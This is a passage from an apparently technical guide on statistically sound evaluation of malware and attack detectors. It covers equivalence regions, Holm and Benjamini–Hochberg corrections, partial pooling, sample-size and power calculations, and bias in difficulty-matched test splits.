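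The method can also show that two models are practically equivalent, which a nonsignificant test result cannot. Benavoli and colleagues made 540 pairwise comparisons of five classifiers on 54 datasets. The corrected t-test found no significant difference in 341 comparisons, and in 74 of those the probability of practical equivalence was above 95%. Of the 199 significant differences, 142 had at least a 95% probability of being practically important, 6 were practically nil, and 51 remained undecided.

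Across all 54 datasets, a Bayesian version of the Wilcoxon test showed similar contrasts with the ordinary test. For two variants of a decision tree, the ordinary test gave p < 0.001, but the Bayesian test gave a probability of essentially 100% that the two were practically equivalent. For two refinements of a simple probabilistic classifier, the ordinary test gave p = 0.65 and the Bayesian test gave a 96% probability of practical equivalence.

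For malware, their hierarchical model seems the most useful. It assumes that each dataset has its own true difference, drawn from a common distribution, and estimates the mean of that distribution. If we replace datasets with families, the mean is A's average lead on families like those in the test. The model accounts for some families having noisier results than others, which a test on the differences alone does not. For individual samples, the Bayesian method that Bowyer and colleagues recommend for small paired tests is simpler. Its parameters are a recall for each detector and a correlation between their results.

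A common objection is that the result depends on the width of the equivalence region. *Fusion or Confusion?* (2025) reports a 79% probability that one model beats a simpler baseline when the region is ±0.5 points, 72% at ±1 point, and 37% at ±2 points. In *Knowing When to Stop* (2026), one of nine comparisons counted as equivalent with a region of ±0.005, and eight did with ±0.05.

*A Bayesian Bradley-Terry model to compare multiple ML algorithms* (2022) points out that a region of practical equivalence chosen for accuracy does not carry over to other measures. A one-point difference in recall may be negligible for a detector that is one of several defences, but a one-point increase in the false positive rate would be a disaster on hundreds of millions of machines. This seems more a reason to choose the region before seeing the results, based on the harm each kind of error would do, than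 an objection to the method. Readers can at least see which region was chosen, whereas with a p-value of 0.03 they have to guess whether the difference matters.

The prior matters more when there are few families or splits. The prior behind the 86% figure treats a 40-point lead as no less plausible than a 1-point lead. If most new detectors improve on old ones by a point or less, 86% is too high. A prior also implies a probability of equivalence before any data arrive, as *Connecting Bayes factor and the Region of Practical Equivalence (ROPE) Procedure* (2019) makes explicit. The hierarchical model's prior spreads the average difference evenly between −100 and +100 points, so it gives only a 1% probability to a difference within ±1 point.

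Benavoli and colleagues checked their signed-rank version by moving its prior to the extreme in each direction. For one pair of classifiers, the probability that one was practically better stayed between 89% and 90%. But they had 54 datasets, and the prior counted as only half an observation. With five families, the same prior would have about ten times the weight.

Frequentist methods can also account for practical importance, so the choice is less stark than *Time for a Change* suggests. An analyst can compute an ordinary interval for the difference and check whether it lies entirely inside or outside the region. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), a comparison of automatic graders, similarly uses two one-sided tests, which can show that two graders differ by less than a set margin.

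## Reading results for many families at once

Two detectors tested on the 184 malware families of Patel and colleagues would produce 184 differences in recall, and most readers would go straight to the largest ones. Suppose the detectors have exactly the same true recall on every family, and an analyst runs a paired test such as McNemar's on each family at the 5% level. On average, the analyst will find 184 × 0.05 = 9.2 significant differences, all of them false. The chance of finding none is about one in 12,500. (Exact tests on small families reject less often than 5%, so the average would be somewhat lower there.)

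About half of the false findings will favour each detector. If the developers of one detector report only the four or five families where it won, readers will credit it with strengths it does not have. *Replicability Analysis for Natural Language Processing* (2017) warns of the same mistake with datasets, where declaring algorithm A better on each dataset with a p-value below 0.05 can produce a very large number of false claims.

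Running fewer tests does not help if the analyst chooses them after seeing the results. Someone who scans the table and tests only the three widest gaps has in effect tested all 184. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) adds that choosing the metric and cutoff after seeing the data also raises the effective number of tests far above the reported number.

### Two error rates

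The family-wise error rate is the probability of at least one false finding in a set of tests. "Family" here means the set of tests, not a malware family.

*Controlling the False Discovery Rate* (Benjamini and Hochberg, 1995) defines the false discovery rate as the expected share of findings that are false, counting the share as zero when there are no findings. If no true differences exist, every finding is false and the false discovery rate equals the family-wise error rate. Otherwise it is usually lower. An analyst who finds 40 differences, 2 of them false, has made a family-wise error, but only 5% of the findings are false.

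Benjamini and Hochberg argue that the family-wise rate matters when one false finding is likely to spoil the overall conclusion. This applies to a paper whose main claim is that a detector beats its rival on one particular family. They recommend the false discovery rate for separate decisions about many subgroups. A security team choosing which families to send to a second detector faces similar decisions, and a few wrong entries in its list would waste some effort without making the rest useless.

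### Holm and Benjamini–Hochberg on eight p-values

The simplest control of the family-wise rate is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% level by the number of tests. Holm (1979), in *A Simple Sequentially Rejective Multiple Test Procedure*, improved on it. With K tests at level α, Holm's procedure is:

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the smallest with α/K, the next with α/(K − 1), and so on up to α/1.
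3. Stop at the first p-value above its threshold. Only those before it count as findings.

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure compares the i-th smallest of K p-values with i × q/K, where q is the false discovery rate the analyst will accept. It counts the largest p-value at or below its threshold, and all smaller ones, as findings.

Here are invented p-values for eight families, with α and q both at 0.05:

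| Rank | p-value | Holm threshold | Benjamini–Hochberg threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.0063 | 0.0063 |
| 2 | 0.007 | 0.0071 | 0.0125 |
| 3 | 0.020 | 0.0083 | 0.0188 |
| 4 | 0.024 | 0.0100 | 0.0250 |
| 5 | 0.030 | 0.0125 | 0.0313 |
| 6 | 0.041 | 0.0167 | 0.0375 |
| 7 | 0.450 | 0.0250 | 0.0438 |
| 8 | 0.810 | 0.0500 | 0.0500 |

Without a correction, six families would count as findings. Bonferroni leaves one. Holm leaves two because it stops at the third-smallest p-value, 0.020. Benjamini–Hochberg leaves five. It keeps the third family, even though that family's p-value is above its own threshold, because the fifth p-value is below its threshold.

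Holm's procedure keeps the probability of any false positive at or below α. To see why, suppose m of the K families have no true difference. The probability that any of those m has a p-value of α/m or less is at most m × α/m = α. At most K − m families can come before the first of the m, so its threshold is at most α/m. If all m p-values are above α/m, the procedure therefore stops before declaring a difference for any of them. This holds however the tests depend on one another. Holm's thresholds are never stricter than Bonferroni's, so there is no reason to use plain Bonferroni for tests like these.

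Benjamini and Hochberg's proof assumes that the tests are independent. This is reasonable for two finished detectors and families that share no files, but less so if near copies of one file appear under several family names. Neither procedure can fix p-values that are individually wrong, for example because a test treated near copies within a family as independent samples.

Benjamini and Hochberg reanalyzed a trial that compared two heart-attack treatments on 15 outcomes, nine of which had p-values below 0.05. After a Bonferroni correction, only three findings remain significant, all about allergic reactions and bleeding. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure adds a fourth, the reduction in deaths, which had a p-value of 0.0095.

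### The cost of a correction

Stricter thresholds require more data. Kotawala calculates that a Bonferroni correction for 40 comparisons of language models requires 2.11 times as many questions. The same formula gives a multiplier of about 2.6 for 184 comparisons.

Small families may have too few samples to reach significance, however much the detectors differ on them. The first Holm threshold for 184 tests is 0.00027. An exact McNemar test can give a p-value that low only if there are at least 13 samples that one detector classifies correctly and the other doesn't. If there are exactly 13, the same detector must be correct on all of them. With ten samples per family, the smallest possible p-value is 0.002, so such a family can never be the first to pass Holm's procedure. Benjamini–Hochberg could count that p-value as significant, but only if at least eight families had p-values that low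 or lower.

Another objection is that the verdict on one family depends on which others are in the table. Adding a ninth family with a p-value of 0.60 to the list above would cut Holm's findings from two to one and Benjamini–Hochberg's from five to two, without any change to the original eight. *An Approach to Multiple Comparison Benchmark Evaluations that is Stable Under Manipulation* (2023) shows that Holm's correction has the same effect on comparisons of classifiers. It argues that benchmarks should control the error for each pair instead, because researchers can otherwise manipulate a result by choosing which comparisons to include.

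That seems right for a pair someone chose before the test, but it doesn't help a reader searching 184 differences for the interesting ones. Declaring the set of tests before seeing any p-values, as Kotawala does, removes most opportunities for manipulation. For malware, the declaration should include the family labels, since merging or splitting families also changes K.

### Why the extremes move on a retest

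Suppose all 184 families have a true recall of 70% and the test has ten samples from each. By chance, about five families will score 10 out of 10, and about two will score 3 or lower. On ten new samples from each family, both groups will average about 70%. Statisticians call this regression toward the mean. With 2,000 samples per family, sampling error is so small that a retest would change little.

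Because some families are harder to detect than others, extreme scores usually move only part of the way toward the average on a retest. The lowest-scoring family is probably hard to detect, but its test samples were probably also harder than usual for that family. It will be just as hard to detect on a retest, but the new samples will probably be more typical. When family sizes vary, the smallest families tend to have both the highest and the lowest scores, because chance affects their scores most.

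This can make a useless repair look successful. If a team picks the ten worst families, retrains its detector and tests it on new files, recall on those families will probably rise even if the retraining did nothing. Rullo tested a repair on the 23 families in which MalConv had missed at least one of ten samples, and reused the same ten. Reusing them rules out chance differences between test samples, but the first training run could still have done worse than usual on those families by chance. The comparison also left out families with perfect scores, whose recall could only have fallen.

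A family that passes a strict significance test also tends to show an exaggerated difference, because a family is more likely to pass when chance has enlarged its difference. With enough samples, the analyst can avoid both problems by choosing the interesting families on one half of the data and measuring them on the other. With ten samples per family, this leaves only five to measure, so a model of the whole table is more useful.

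### Partial pooling

Partial pooling is a compromise between reporting each family's raw recall and giving every family the overall average. Its estimates are closer to the average for families with few samples.

The beta-binomial model assumes that true recalls vary between families according to a Beta(a, b) distribution, and that detections within a family are binomial. For x detections in n samples, the estimate is

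shrunken recall = (x + a) / (n + a + b)

This is the formula for a Bayesian estimate of one family's recall, except that a and b now come from the other families instead of a conventional prior. If recall has mean μ and between-family variance σ_B², then

a + b = μ(1 − μ)/σ_B² − 1

and a is μ times that sum. The variance σ_B² has to exclude sampling error, or the model will shrink too little. A tutorial for Stan, a program for Bayesian modelling, shows how to fit the whole model at once, which also accounts for the uncertainty in a and b.

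Suppose a is 7 and b is 3, which means a mean recall of 70% and a standard deviation between families of about 14 points. The model in effect adds ten imaginary samples to every family, seven of them detected:

| Detected | Raw recall | Shrunken recall | Wilson interval from the raw count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 10 | 20% | 9/20 = 45% | 5.7% to 51.0% |
| 400 of 2,000 | 20% | 407/2,010 = 20.2% | 18.3% to 21.8% |

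Both families have the same raw recall, but on a retest we should expect about 45% from the first and 20% from the second. The result for the small family depends heavily on how much recall varies between families. If the standard deviation were 30 points, as in the earlier invented test, the small family's shrunken recall would be only 26%, because a true recall near 20% would be much less surprising.

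The shrunken recall is a weighted average of the raw recall and μ, with a weight on the raw recall of

w = n / (n + a + b)

*Statistical comparison of classifiers through Bayesian hierarchical modelling* proves, for a similar model with normal distributions, that shrinkage multiplies the mean squared error by w. In this example, w is one half for families with ten samples, so their typical error falls from 13.8 to 9.8 points. The error hardly changes for families with 2,000 samples.

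The proof assumes that the model is right, but some evidence from practice also supports shrinkage. Medical researchers face the same problem when they estimate treatment effects in subgroups of patients. *Unified implementation and comparison of Bayesian shrinkage methods for treatment effect estimation* (2026) notes a tendency to over-interpret extreme estimates and cites results from identical late-stage trials, which suggest that shrinkage can predict better than the standard estimates.

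Partial pooling can also replace a correction for multiple tests. Applying it to the differences between two detectors pulls the noisiest differences towards the average and makes false findings less common. Benavoli and colleagues discuss this option for comparing several classifiers but rely on their region of practical equivalence to limit false alarms.

### Blind spots

The main objection to shrinkage is that it can hide a family the detector mostly misses. If the family with 2 of 10 detected has a true recall of 15%, a reported recall of 45% is badly misleading, and security teams care about exactly such families. Shrinkage reduces the average error over all families but increases the error for some unusual ones.

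*Using shrinkage methods to estimate treatment effects in overlapping subgroups* (2024) measured this in simulated clinical trials. In one scenario, the treatment failed in a single subgroup. The standard estimates, which use no shrinkage, identified that subgroup 51% of the time. Ridge shrinkage, which pulls all subgroups towards the average, identified it only 20% of the time. The horseshoe, which shrinks small deviations strongly and mostly leaves large ones alone, identified it 65% of the time. Averaged over all subgroups, the standard estimates still had the largest error. Shrinkage can therefore hide a blind spot or help to find it, depending on the method. A beta-binomial model with a single hump, like Beta(7, 3), is probably closer to ridge.

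The usual reply is to report the raw count and an interval beside the shrunken recall. The choice of interval matters because the model's own 95% interval for the small family, about 24% to 67%, excludes the 20% the detector actually scored. The Wilson interval from the raw count, 5.7% to 51.0%, shows that a severe blind spot is still possible and that the family needs more samples.

The model also treats families as exchangeable, meaning that nothing known before the test sets one apart from another. If the family with 2 of 10 uses a packing method absent from the detector's training data, 70% is the wrong average to pull it towards. It would be better to pool it with other families packed the same way, or to leave it unpooled if there are none.

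### Three large families and four small ones

A handful of families provides little data for estimating a and b, so simpler reporting makes more sense. *Escalate or Close* (Kisielewicz, Kędziora and Nguyen, 2026) tested models that screen web requests and pass suspicious ones to a slower examiner. They withheld one of seven attack families at a time and set each model's threshold to escalate 5% of benign traffic. The share of withheld attacks that a model escalates is therefore its recall on a new family at a 5% false positive rate.

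The three families with more than 1,000 test attacks supply the main results. The other four are case studies with Wilson intervals. If a model escalates every attack in a small family, the lower limits are:

| Family | Test attacks | Lower limit if all escalated |
|---|---|---|
| SQL injection | 427 | 99% |
| Log4Shell | 104 | 96% |
| XML external entities | 35 | 90% |
| Shellshock | 23 | 85% |

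ModernBERT, a small language model trained on the known families, escalated all 23 Shellshock attacks, and a simpler model based on short character sequences escalated 21 (91%). A difference of two attacks is a weak basis for ranking the models. Of the 2,858 path traversal attacks, ModernBERT escalated 56% and the simpler model escalated 3%.

Kisielewicz and colleagues also limited the number of formal tests. Before the first run with a withheld family, they wrote an internal plan with three primary comparisons for the models then in the study. They applied Holm's correction to those comparisons and called everything else exploratory. Models added later got a separate correction. One comparison measured how much more often a model confidently calls an attack benign when the attack's family is new. For Jev, a commercial model, the increase was 0.4 points, with an interval of 0.1 to 0.8. The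 interval excludes zero, but the increase was not significant after Holm's correction. ModernBERT's increase was 20.8 points, which was significant after the correction.

Jev and a rival, Clef, escalated at least 97.6% of the tested attacks in every withheld family, but their true recall could be lower. Shellshock had only 23 attacks, so even a model that escalated all of them could have a true recall as low as 85%.

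The Wilson intervals also leave out variation between training runs. ModernBERT escalated 82% of the Log4Shell attacks on average over its three main runs, which gives an interval of roughly 74% to 88%. Over seven training runs on the same data, the figure ranged from 60% to 96%.

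## How many samples, families and splits are needed

The formulas that give an interval's width for a given sample size can also give the sample size needed for a given width. A team can therefore work out before collecting any data that 23 attacks are too few to establish a recall above 90%.

### Samples for one family

Anglin calculated how many positives a 95% Agresti–Coull interval needs to reach a chosen half-width:

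| True recall | ±10 points | ±7.5 points | ±5 points | ±2.5 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 78 | 140 | 320 | 1,288 |
| 80% | 61 | 108 | 245 | 983 |
| 90% | 40 | 69 | 145 | 562 |
| 95% | 31 | 48 | 93 | 314 |

Halving the interval's width takes roughly four times as many samples. Nobody knows the true recall in advance, so it is safer to plan for a lower value than expected. If a team expects 95% recall and collects 93 samples, but recall turns out to be 80%, the interval will extend about 8 points each way instead of 5. The interval is widest at a recall of 50%, where a half-width of 5 points takes about 380 samples.

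These numbers count only positives. If one prompt in ten is an attack, finding 145 attacks means labelling about 1,450 prompts. Tomás-Valiente, in *Uncertain performance*, proposes stratifying the texts by the classifier's predicted probability before choosing which to label. In simulations, this made the estimates more precise without biasing them, especially when positives were rare. The sample still has to include some low-scoring texts, because the missed attacks are among them.

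Many malware families are too small for this. *EMBER2024* contains 6,787 families, and 3,124 of them have five files or fewer. The Wilson lower limit for five detections out of five is 57%, so for nearly half the families, even a perfect score would not show that recall is above 57%.

### More files or more families

Small families are much more useful for estimating the average recall over families. With G families of B samples each, the standard error of the average is

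√((σ_B² + σ_W²/B) / G)

where σ_B² is the variance of true recall between families and σ_W² is the average variance within them. Suppose the mean recall is 70% and true recall has a standard deviation of 10 points between families, a little less than in the ransomware data of Iqbal and colleagues. Then σ_B² is 0.01 and σ_W² is 0.20, which gives these standard errors in percentage points:

| Samples per family | 10 families | 20 families | 40 families | 80 families |
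|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.5 | 3.9 | 2.7 | 1.9 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 2.4 | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| 2,000 | 3.2 | 2.2 | 1.6 | 1.1 |

Increasing the number of samples per family from 10 to 100 cuts the standard error by 37%, but increasing it from 100 to 2,000 cuts the error by only another 8%. Starting from ten families of 100 samples, adding two more families of the same size would reduce the standard error as much as adding 19,000 samples from the original ten. A thousand families with five samples each would give a standard error of 0.7 points.

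The same trade-off appears when the total number of samples is fixed. In an example from Anglin, an analyst can label 400 texts, the metric is 90% and the intraclass correlation is 0.1. The interval extends 4.3 points each way with 10 texts per person and 9.3 points with 50, partly because 50 texts per person leaves only eight people.

New families usually cost more to obtain than new files. If adding a family costs c times as much as adding a sample to an existing one, the standard error for a given budget is smallest when

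B = √(c × σ_W² / σ_B²)

With the numbers above and c = 100, the best choice is about 45 samples per family. If true recall had a standard deviation of 30 points between families, the best choice would be about 12.

When the number of families is fixed, some goals cannot be met however many samples each family has. *Sample size calculations for cluster randomised controlled trials* (Hemming, Girling and colleagues, 2011) gives a quick check for medical trials. The number of clusters must exceed the sample size that independent observations would require multiplied by the intraclass correlation. Otherwise, no cluster size is large enough. One planned trial had 20 teams of midwives in each arm and aimed to detect a rise in breastfeeding from 40% to 50%. Independent observations would have required 385 women per arm. With a correlation of 0.005, 22 women per team would be enough. With a correlation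 of 0.07, the product is 27, so even an unlimited number of women per team could not give the trial 80% power to detect the rise.

For recall, the check works like this. A half-width of 5 points at 70% recall takes 320 independent samples. A standard deviation of 10 points between families means an intraclass correlation of about 0.048, and 320 × 0.048 is about 15. Fifteen families are therefore too few, however many files they have. Twenty families would need about 64 files each, and thirty would need about 21. With a standard deviation of 30 points between families, the minimum rises to about 137 families. (These figures use the normal multiplier of 1.96, so the true requirements are slightly higher when families are few.)

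### Power and the smallest detectable difference

Power is the probability that a test gives a significant result when there is a true difference of a given size. Researchers usually aim for 80% power at the 5% significance level. The smallest detectable difference is the true difference at which the test reaches that power. Smaller differences can still give significant results, but less often.

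For n paired differences with a standard deviation of s, the usual approximation is

smallest detectable difference ≈ (1.96 + 0.84) × s / √n

The observed average has to be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero to count as significant. If the true gap is 0.84 standard errors beyond that threshold, the observed average will fall short of the threshold only 20% of the time.

With few families, s itself is uncertain, so the calculation should use the t distribution. *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research* recommends the exact version for groups smaller than about 30. If the difference in recall between two detectors has a standard deviation of 10 points across families, the two versions give:

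| Families | Approximation | Paired t-test |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 12.5 points | 17 points |
| 10 | 8.9 points | 10 points |
| 20 | 6.3 points | 6.6 points |
| 40 | 4.4 points | 4.5 points |
| 80 | 3.1 points | 3.2 points |

The sign-flip and Wilcoxon tests can't reach significance with five families, so for them no gap is large enough.

A standard deviation of 10 points is realistic, since *VOLTRON*'s lead over MaMaDroid had a standard deviation of 9.5 points across its five folds. If the lead varied that much across five families, the true lead would have to be about 16 points for a test to have 80% power to detect it. *VOLTRON*'s average lead was 11.3 points.

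A test with low power also tends to exaggerate the leads that do reach significance. With five families and a measured standard deviation of 10 points, only an average lead above 12.4 points is significant. A detector with a true lead of 5 points can then reach significance only if its measured lead is more than twice the true one. Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020), in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, found that low power was common in language research. For MRPC, the task of judging whether two sentences mean the same thing, they estimated that the 1,725 test examples could reliably reveal an improvement of 1.62 points over the best model, but the improvements claimed in papers averaged 0.63 points.

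Benchmark developers could calculate this for their users. *MedHELM* (2025), a set of medical tests for language models, lists the smallest detectable difference for each of its datasets, which ranges from 0.8 to 8.7 points. *evalci* (2026), a software library, calculates how many items a test needs to detect a difference of a chosen size.

Repeating a test on the same items reduces uncertainty only up to a point. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, divides the variance of a paired difference into a part from the choice of questions and a part from random variation in each model's answers. Repetition reduces only the second part. In one example with 198 questions, asking each question ten times instead of once lowers the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points, and unlimited repetition would lower it only to 6.6. For the same reason, *Code-Anchored Review Feedback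 Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026), which tested how language models edit code, bases its statistical power on its 36 tasks rather than on the 13 runs of each task.

#### When the formula is too optimistic

The formula assumes roughly normal differences, but differences in recall can be far from normal. Suppose detectors A and B perform identically on 90% of families, and on the other 10% A detects every sample and B detects none. The average gap is 10 points and the standard deviation is 30. For 20 families, the t-test calculation gives 29% power. But a t-test reaches significance only if A and B differ on at least four of the 20 families, which happens 13% of the time. The sign-flip test needs six, which happens about 1% of the time. It would need roughly 80 families in total to reach 80% power.

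Card and colleagues recommend simulation, which can handle such cases:

1. Assume a true difference and a realistic pattern of variation.
2. Generate many artificial datasets of the planned size.
3. Run the planned test on each.
4. Take as the power the share of datasets in which the result is significant and has the right sign.

The assumed variation can come from a pilot study, earlier results or validation data. For a test across families, the validation data should contain families absent from training, or the simulated differences will probably vary too little. Card and colleagues advise against calculating a test's power from its own observed result, because that adds no information about whether the result was due to chance.

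### Training runs and splits

Testing on more families does not remove the effect of a lucky training run that raises recall on all of them. Suppose this effect has a standard deviation of 3 points for each of two training methods, about the same as the variation in accuracy between Akhi's three runs. Comparing one run of each method then gives a standard error of at least 4.2 points, even with unlimited families, and this error cannot be estimated from single runs. The smallest detectable difference is about 9 points with three independent runs of each method, about 6 with five, and about 4 with ten. Variation between families increases these figures.

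Repeated random splits of one dataset are not independent runs, and using more than ten or fifteen adds little statistical power. A team needs several independent training runs only if its claim is about a training method rather than one finished detector.

### Splits matched in difficulty

A team that cannot collect more families can try to reduce the noise instead. Patel and colleagues did this by building splits of similar difficulty. Using splits of consistent, medium difficulty should increase statistical power, because fewer of them are too easy or too hard to show a difference between two detectors.

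Their search uses MalConv's recall for every pair of a training family and a test family. It takes a target recall and a tolerance, initially 5 points:

1. List all pairs of a training family and a test family for which recall is within the tolerance of the target.
2. Draw a pair at random and discard it if either family already has that role in the split.
3. Add the pair if recall is also within the tolerance for every combination of the new families with those already chosen.
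4. Stop when there are ten training families and ten test families.
5. If the search gets stuck, widen the tolerance by 5 points and continue with the families chosen so far.

The target was 90% for Easy splits, 50% for Medium and 25% for Hard. Patel and colleagues trained and tested four detectors on the ten splits at each level. One was a model based on byte n-grams, which are short sequences of bytes. The table gives accuracy in percent:

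| Test | Byte n-grams | MalConv | MalConvGCT | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal data | 94.87 | 91.14 | 93.29 | 99.64 |
| Easy splits | 79.48 | 85.88 | 83.43 | 99.08 |
| Medium splits | 66.06 | 63.81 | 61.51 | 90.80 |
| Hard splits | 58.52 | 44.73 | 33.49 | 72.80 |

The search clearly found difficult families. Although it used only MalConv's results, it also made the test much harder for XGBoost, a far more accurate detector with a different kind of input. XGBoost can improve by at most 0.36 points on normal data, compared with 27 points on the Hard splits.

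Lower accuracy can widen the gap between two detectors, but it does not guarantee more power, because the variance of each result also grows as accuracy falls towards 50%. XGBoost's lead over MalConv grows from 8.5 points on normal data to 28.1 on the Hard splits, a factor of 3.3. If the two detectors' errors were independent, the sampling error of the difference would grow by a factor of 2.3 for the same number of files. Power would still increase, but the lead would grow by a factor of only about 1.4 relative to its sampling error.

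Matching difficulty should help more with the variation between families and splits. If it cut the standard deviation of the paired differences from 10 points to 5, seven families would be enough to detect a gap that would otherwise require about twenty. But a paired comparison already cancels most of the difficulty that two detectors share, so matching may help less here than it would in estimating a single detector's recall.

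Patel and colleagues show that MalConvGCT's recall during training stays in a similar range for splits of the same level, but they did not measure the gain or run a power analysis or significance test. With ten independent splits, a paired t-test has 80% power when the true gap is about equal to the standard deviation of the per-split differences. Detecting a true gap the size of MalConv's 2.3-point lead over MalConvGCT on the Medium splits with that power would require a standard deviation of at most about 2.3 points. The published averages are not enough to check this.

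The ten splits are not fully independent either, because a family can appear in several of them. A test family that happens to suit one detector can therefore count in its favour several times. Patel and colleagues argue that this does not affect the results, since they trained a separate model for each split, but separate training only keeps test families out of each model's training data. The search may also select the same families more often than random selection would, since only some combinations fit the target. Ten splits contain at most 100 different test families and possibly far fewer, so an analyst should group the results by family before testing them.

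### Who chose the difficult families

MalConv's results determined which families went into the splits, and this may have affected its ranking. The Easy splits came from a search for families that MalConv detects well, and the Hard splits from a search for families that it misses. MalConv is behind the byte n-gram model by 3.7 points on normal data and 13.8 points on the Hard splits, but ahead by 6.4 points on the Easy splits. MalConvGCT, an extension of MalConv, shows the same pattern. Even if the n-gram model is better at detecting unfamiliar malware, that would not explain why it does worse than MalConv on the Easy splits.

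Tests of language models have shown a similar effect. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, used 18 models in turn to remove easy questions from test sets. Stronger filtering models made the tests harder for nearly all the tested models, but their ranking depended on the filter. Models that shared a pretrained base with the filter did especially badly. On a test of whether one sentence implies another, most models scored 80% to 90% before filtering. After filtering with the strongest model, none exceeded 45%, so a few questions could change the ranking.

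Li (2026), in *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?*, measured how much a model's score drops when that model helps choose the questions. Li simulated this with the programming benchmark BigCodeBench by keeping the tasks that most models on a panel failed. Being on the panel lowered a model's score by about 4 points when the panel had eight models and by 0.4 points when it had 96. About a third of this penalty remained when Li scored the models on answers to differently worded prompts, which had not been used to select the tasks. The search for malware splits is like a panel with one model, but the size of its penalty is unknown because Patel and colleagues retrained MalConv before testing it.

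Difficult tests can still be useful for ranking. *Searching the Internet for Challenging Benchmarks at Scale* (2025) found that texts chosen for difficulty separated models better than random texts and gave a ranking closer to the full collection's. Li compared three filtered coding benchmarks with the larger collections they were filtered from and could not establish that any pair of models had changed order. The risk of misranking seems greatest when scores approach chance or when the tested models are closely related to the model used for filtering. Both conditions may apply to MalConvGCT on the Hard splits.

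MalConvGCT's accuracy there is also hard to interpret. The stated split sizes imply that half the test files are benign, so a detector that flagged nothing would score 50%. An accuracy of 33.49% would mean that MalConvGCT flagged at least 33% of the benign files, whatever its recall. Without separate figures for recall and false positive rate, readers cannot tell how much of MalConv's 11.2-point lead comes from catching more malware.

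None of these accuracies estimates performance on the next new family, because the search chose families to meet a target. The same is true of differences in accuracy between detectors. Suppose detector A beats detector B by 11 points on hard families, which make up 10% of the families encountered in use. If A trails B by more than about 1.2 points on the other 90%, A is worse on average.

Difficulty-matched splits are therefore best for an early comparison of designs, with a detector outside the comparison choosing the families. To estimate recall in use, a team should test the winner on families drawn at random or on malware that appeared after the training data. Patel and colleagues lacked the dates needed to split by time. *Measuring Duplication, Leakage, and Rendering Dependence in Malware-as-Image Benchmarks* (2026) split MOTIF, a dated malware collection, by time and trained an image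 classifier on pictures of the files. Its accuracy was 20.6% on later samples and 45.4% on random splits with the same number of samples per family. Part of the difference arose because the training data in the split by time contained fewer near-copies of the test files. A split by time can thus be difficult even when no model chooses the test families.

### What to report

A reader can check most claims about recall if the report states:

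- The number of test samples and detections in each family, how many near-copies the team removed, and how it chose the families. If a model helped to choose them, the report should name it.
- The target of inference, meaning one trained model or a training method, on these families or on new ones, and whether the average gives equal weight to families or to samples.
- The unit of resampling, such as the file, the family or the code base, and how many of these units there are. Miller recommends printing the number of clusters beside the number of questions.
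- The number of splits and seeds, what changed from one run to the next, and how many families the splits share. For one of its comparisons, *Measuring Duplication, Leakage, and Rendering Dependence in Malware-as-Image Benchmarks* gives no spread between seeds, because every seed used the same mix of test families and so could not show the relevant variation.
- The threshold rule, including the intended false positive rate, the data that set the threshold and the rate on the test. *A First Look at System One Decision Models for Malware Detection* (2026) tuned and calibrated its detectors on malware from November and December 2019, with a stated 1% threshold, and tested them on malware from January to September 2020. It also kept all versions of a benign program in the same part of the data.
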